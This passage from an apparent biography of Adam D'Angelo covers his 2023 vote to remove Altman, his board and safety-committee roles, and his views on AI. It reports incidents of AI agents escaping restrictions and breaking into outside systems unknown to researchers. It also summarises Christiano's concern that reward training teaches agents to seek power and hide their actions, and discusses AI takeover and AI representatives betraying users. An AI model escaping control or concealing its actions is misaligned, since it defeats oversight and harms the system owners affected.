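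McCauley recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor as a possible director earlier in 2023, and that Taylor had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. She doubted that Taylor could be impartial, but D'Angelo accepted him as chair anyway. In 2026 Taylor told the jury that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members".

### The conflict-of-interest charge

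On 6 November 2023, eleven days before Altman's removal, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could build custom chatbots. These closely resembled the bots people made on Poe, and the timing led to accusations that D'Angelo voted against Altman to protect his own company. Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo in April, which gave D'Angelo a possible personal grievance.

Removing Altman took four votes, so D'Angelo's motives mattered as much as anyone's, even though the other three directors had their own reasons. But it is hard to see what Quora stood to gain from the removal. OpenAI had already announced its custom chatbots, and neither Murati nor Shear was appointed to stop the company selling products. Poe also relied on OpenAI's models, so D'Angelo would have damaged his own product if OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to leave and the company had collapsed that week.

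The other directors' stated reasons do not involve Poe. Toner wrote in November 2023 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she told the court in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. None of McCauley's six reasons concerns custom chatbots. D'Angelo's questions about the Startup Fund show that he had doubts about Altman's candour unrelated to Quora. The argument that he acted to benefit Poe relies almost entirely on the date of one product launch.

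A better objection is that he should not have been in this position at all. He saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, months before the public saw the model and around the time Quora began building Poe. Quora was already interested in language models, and no evidence has emerged that D'Angelo used anything he learned as a director. Still, anyone planning a chatbot business would have found the demonstration valuable.

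The board's test for conflicts covered directors whose companies trained rival models, but not directors whose markets OpenAI itself entered. D'Angelo did not need to disclose Poe, because it was public and the directors had argued about it in April. In the testimony that Heath published, neither Toner nor McCauley mentions any further discussion of his conflict after OpenAI announced its custom chatbots.

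D'Angelo did not recuse himself from the vote. If he had, the motion would have failed, with three votes out of six. If Altman had succeeded in removing D'Angelo in April and nobody had replaced him, the motion could have passed with the votes of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, a majority on a board of five.

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Altman had agreed to. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed him.

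In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it, including about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that the review had found other motives for the removal, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. OpenAI had announced in March that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, in which three of the six reasons involve safety reviews. The two accounts are compatible only if the directors cared more about whether Altman had told the truth about those reviews than about whether the products were dangerous.

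WilmerHale's reasoning might settle the question, but the firm released no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told The New Yorker that the new directors received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputed his account. D'Angelo sat on the board that accepted the outcome, although the review covered his own vote. Without a report, outsiders cannot learn what he told the lawyers (if they interviewed him) or how much weight they gave to his interest in Poe.

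## OpenAI director since Altman's return, and his stated views on AI

The board that took over in November 2023 had three members: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. This gave D'Angelo a larger share of the vote than at any other time on the board. On 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review, the board grew to seven. Altman rejoined, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Only D'Angelo and Altman had been directors before Altman's removal.

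OpenAI restructured its business on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm, which had capped its investors' returns, became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation kept control of the company through its power to appoint and remove directors.

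D'Angelo has sat on both boards since then. Most of the other directors also sit on both, and Taylor chairs both, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The two banking CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. This overlap probably weakens the Foundation's control in practice, because to overrule the company, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to overrule themselves.

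### The Safety and Security Committee

D'Angelo's most important work on the board since 2023 has been on its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. They had jointly led its research on controlling future AI systems, and Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

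Taylor chaired the new committee, which also included the directors D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee was supposed to check. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

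Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The committee could now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with its concerns, according to Fortune (2024).

D'Angelo was an independent director, but Quora still sold access to OpenAI's models through Poe. A delayed launch would leave Poe without a new model to offer. He could also learn about a model before OpenAI's other business customers did, much as he had with GPT-4 in 2022. There is no evidence that either of these affected his decisions on the committee.

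By September 2026 the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI released a model, Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. That month Paul Christiano joined the committee and the Foundation's board. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and was one of the four safety researchers the board had considered as directors in 2023. He joined after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

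Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He had two main reasons:

- AI may soon be able to do all of the work of AI research. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine or so years.
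- Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done, and Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was real.

A veto over releases only partly addresses this, because the feedback loop that worries Christiano could run entirely inside OpenAI, on models the company never releases. The committee would also need to act on training and internal use, and Christiano did mention slowing development as one thing a company can do.

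D'Angelo is probably still a member of the committee, but the lists that name him date from 2024. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took these issues, but he did not name any of them. D'Angelo appears not to have commented publicly on OpenAI's training pauses or its safety disputes of 2026.

### Statements before ChatGPT

In April 2025, D'Angelo told the music producer Rick Rubin, on Rubin's podcast Tetragrammaton, that programming in high school had made him suspect computers would someday do everything a human can. He tried to build AI products in college, but the technology was not good enough.

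Social networking was booming at the time, and he came to see it as a substitute for AI. In *Bringing AI to the Masses* (2024), an interview with David George of Andreessen Horowitz, he compared social networking to globalisation, which can replace automation by sending work to people elsewhere. Quora was built on the idea that a website could not yet answer a hard question but could find a person who knew the answer.

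When D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in April 2018, he praised work towards general AI done with safety in mind. He did not explain what sort of safety he meant.

His slides for a talk in Tokyo on 17 December 2019 were much bolder. D'Angelo placed AI fourth in a series of changes in how people share knowledge, after language, the printing press and the internet. A diagram titled "Accelerated Coevolution" showed AI improving knowledge sharing, which improved AI further, and so on until "Singularity...". The word usually means a point at which AI progresses too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. The slides gave no date for it and no reason why the loop should keep speeding up.

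Half of this loop clearly works, since language models learn from text that people have put online. D'Angelo told Rubin he expected Quora's answers to become training material, with an opt-out for writers. Whether AI has improved how people share knowledge is less clear, and the decline in Quora's quality is some evidence that it has not. The loop that worried Christiano in 2026 is different, because in it AI does the research and people do not need to contribute anything.

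### Scale and competition, 2024

In his 2023 interviews about Poe, D'Angelo mostly explained why there would be many good models. His predictions were broader by March 2024, when he told George he was "the most excited just about scale", meaning the gains from training larger models on more data with more computing power. He expected exponential progress to continue for many years, and thought the industry's talent and money would overcome the obstacles it met.

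This argument is weak by itself, since plenty of well-funded research fails. But the prediction has held up so far. By the time he spoke to Rubin a year later, OpenAI had found one way past the limits of scale. It had trained models to reason through a problem in steps, which made them much better at mathematics and programming without making them larger.

In the interview with George, four months after the November 2023 vote to remove Altman, D'Angelo was enthusiastic about larger models and faster progress, and he never suggested that companies should hold back. The interview is also the best evidence against the common inference from his vote that he was one of the directors who wanted to slow AI down. His remarks fit the other directors' account of the removal well enough, because a person can want fast progress and still think that a chief executive must be honest with his board.

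D'Angelo expected a great variety of models and products, because many people would adapt models with their own data. But he thought very few companies could afford to build the best models, which took billions of dollars and years of investment in infrastructure. He named OpenAI, Google and "maybe Anthropic", and thought Meta could perhaps get there. He thought these companies could make good profits, but a company a year behind them would find business "brutal", because so many others could train a model of that quality and some would give theirs away.

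The leading group has turned out somewhat larger than he expected. In April 2025 he counted five Western companies in it, adding Elon Musk's xAI and dropping his doubts about Anthropic and Meta. He put the Chinese company DeepSeek slightly below them. In 2026 Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the software company Replit, told Platformer that a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was better at design than Anthropic's Claude. The "maybe" for Anthropic has proved the least accurate part of his forecast, since by late 2026 its models were among the strongest in the world.

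Another of his predictions failed almost immediately. He argued that start-ups had an advantage over Google in AI search because Google could not show answers on all its results pages if a few percent of them might be wrong. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries at the top of search results in the United States. Some early summaries were absurd, including one that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, but Google kept the feature. Users tolerated mistakes from a famous company more than D'Angelo had assumed.

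He was right that mistakes would become rarer without disappearing, and that people would want to know where an answer came from. Chatbots that search the web and link to their sources are now common.

### Work, growth and the "bubble", 2025

D'Angelo made much stronger claims about AI in the Rubin interview than in any earlier one. Asked whether AI was a bubble, he compared it to the beginning of farming and to the industrial revolution. He thought AI would eventually be better than humans at everything, and then "nothing is going to be constrained by human labor anymore". He thought particular investments might fail, but did not think total investment was high compared with what AI could produce.

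He expected some parts of the economy to hold the rest back, because government and regulation change slowly and physical work has to wait for robots. In areas without these bottlenecks, he thought growth could be ten times faster. He gave no date, and economic growth had not come close to that by December 2026.

He saw a lasting role for people in supplying facts. AI can be extremely intelligent and still not know what it is like to live in a particular town, or how a band recorded a song, if nobody has written it down. He also thought people would trust some answers more if they came from a person who had reason to know. Both points are sensible, though they also suit his interests as head of Quora. They offer little help to most workers, since few people earn a living from facts that only they know.

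D'Angelo advised people to keep their options open because the future was too hard to predict. He said companies building AI should also steer the technology towards a good outcome for humanity as far as they could. He was on OpenAI's board at the time, and this is the closest he has come to describing what he thinks a director there should do.

### Safety and control

Rubin also asked about the dangers of AI. D'Angelo began with two that could arise even if AI systems did as they were told. The first was the speed of change, because stable societies depend on change being slow enough for people to adapt. The second was that dictators and criminals currently need many people's cooperation, and AI could do the work without them. He said North Korea's leaders have had to cripple their own economy to keep total control. He argued that the US government and other institutions people depend on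 must have AI that can counter what bad actors do with theirs. This assumes that the people with the strongest AI can be trusted with it, although the need for cooperation limits democratic governments too.

He said that AI taking over was a concern "that should be taken seriously", though he did not know whether it was the most likely outcome. To explain how people might stay in control, he compared AI to lawyers. Clients usually know far less law than their lawyers, but the system still works because each side has a lawyer. In the same way, some AI systems could represent people against other, very powerful ones.

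D'Angelo himself noted that someone could hack your AI representative, or that it could betray you. A lawyer who betrays a client risks losing their career, and a judge is there to stop the worst abuses. AI representatives would probably also be trained in much the same way as the systems they were supposed to restrain. If Christiano is right that this training can teach an agent to hide what it is doing, adding more agents might not help.

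D'Angelo also made more casual comparisons, saying that the United States does not bother to invade most weaker countries because trading with them is better, and that he does not try to kill every ant in his house. Rubin was not fully persuaded by the point about the United States. D'Angelo admitted that people can find an analogy for either conclusion, and thought that an anxious or optimistic temperament affected which one they chose. He wanted the two sides to stop dismissing each other.

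D'Angelo himself concluded, "I would bet that we figure out some way to maintain control". This is compatible with Christiano's view, though it sounds far more relaxed, because someone who believes in a 15% chance of catastrophe within three years should still bet on avoiding it. D'Angelo has not said how large a risk he would accept before using the committee's power to stop a release.

### The conversation with Amjad Masad

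D'Angelo gave his most specific forecast in a conversation with Masad that Andreessen Horowitz published as a podcast on 7 November 2025. According to a16z's *Amjad Masad & Adam D’Angelo* (2025), the firm's summary of the episode, he thought AI was five years from automating remote work, which would be around November 2030. Remote work is a useful test because it covers any job a person can do entirely through a computer and avoids arguments about whether a machine is really intelligent.

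Masad objected that the industry was "brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it". The recording has a chapter on "functional AGI", which seems to mean that companies can automate one job after another by collecting enough examples and tests for each. The resulting system might do a lot of useful work but be unable to pick up an unfamiliar job as a person can.

Masad could be right about this and D'Angelo could still be right about remote work, as long as the brute-force method eventually covers nearly every job. Whether it can depends partly on how much human help the models need. Another chapter in a16z's list is titled "We are in a human expertise regime", and the two men also discussed what happens if AI replaces beginners but not experts. Companies would hire fewer beginners, so fewer people would become experts, and AI companies could then run short of the experts whose knowledge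 they need for training. The chapter titles don't show who made this argument, but it is a difficulty for a five-year forecast because experts' jobs would be the last that AI could replace.

D'Angelo had given a partial answer to Rubin in April. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from human games, then became better than any human by playing against itself. He expected language models to do the same wherever software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming, and then to improve more generally. The first part has come true, and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. In programming, Masad, who had spent 15 years making coding easier to learn, was telling people by 2026 not to bother learning it. The second part is harder to judge, since many remote jobs, such as negotiating a contract or managing a team, don't produce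 an answer that software can check.

One year into D'Angelo's five-year timeline, people still do most remote work. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of its research within 18 months. Christiano himself thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. If OpenAI is right, AI will automate one of the most difficult remote jobs in the world well before D'Angelo's deadline.
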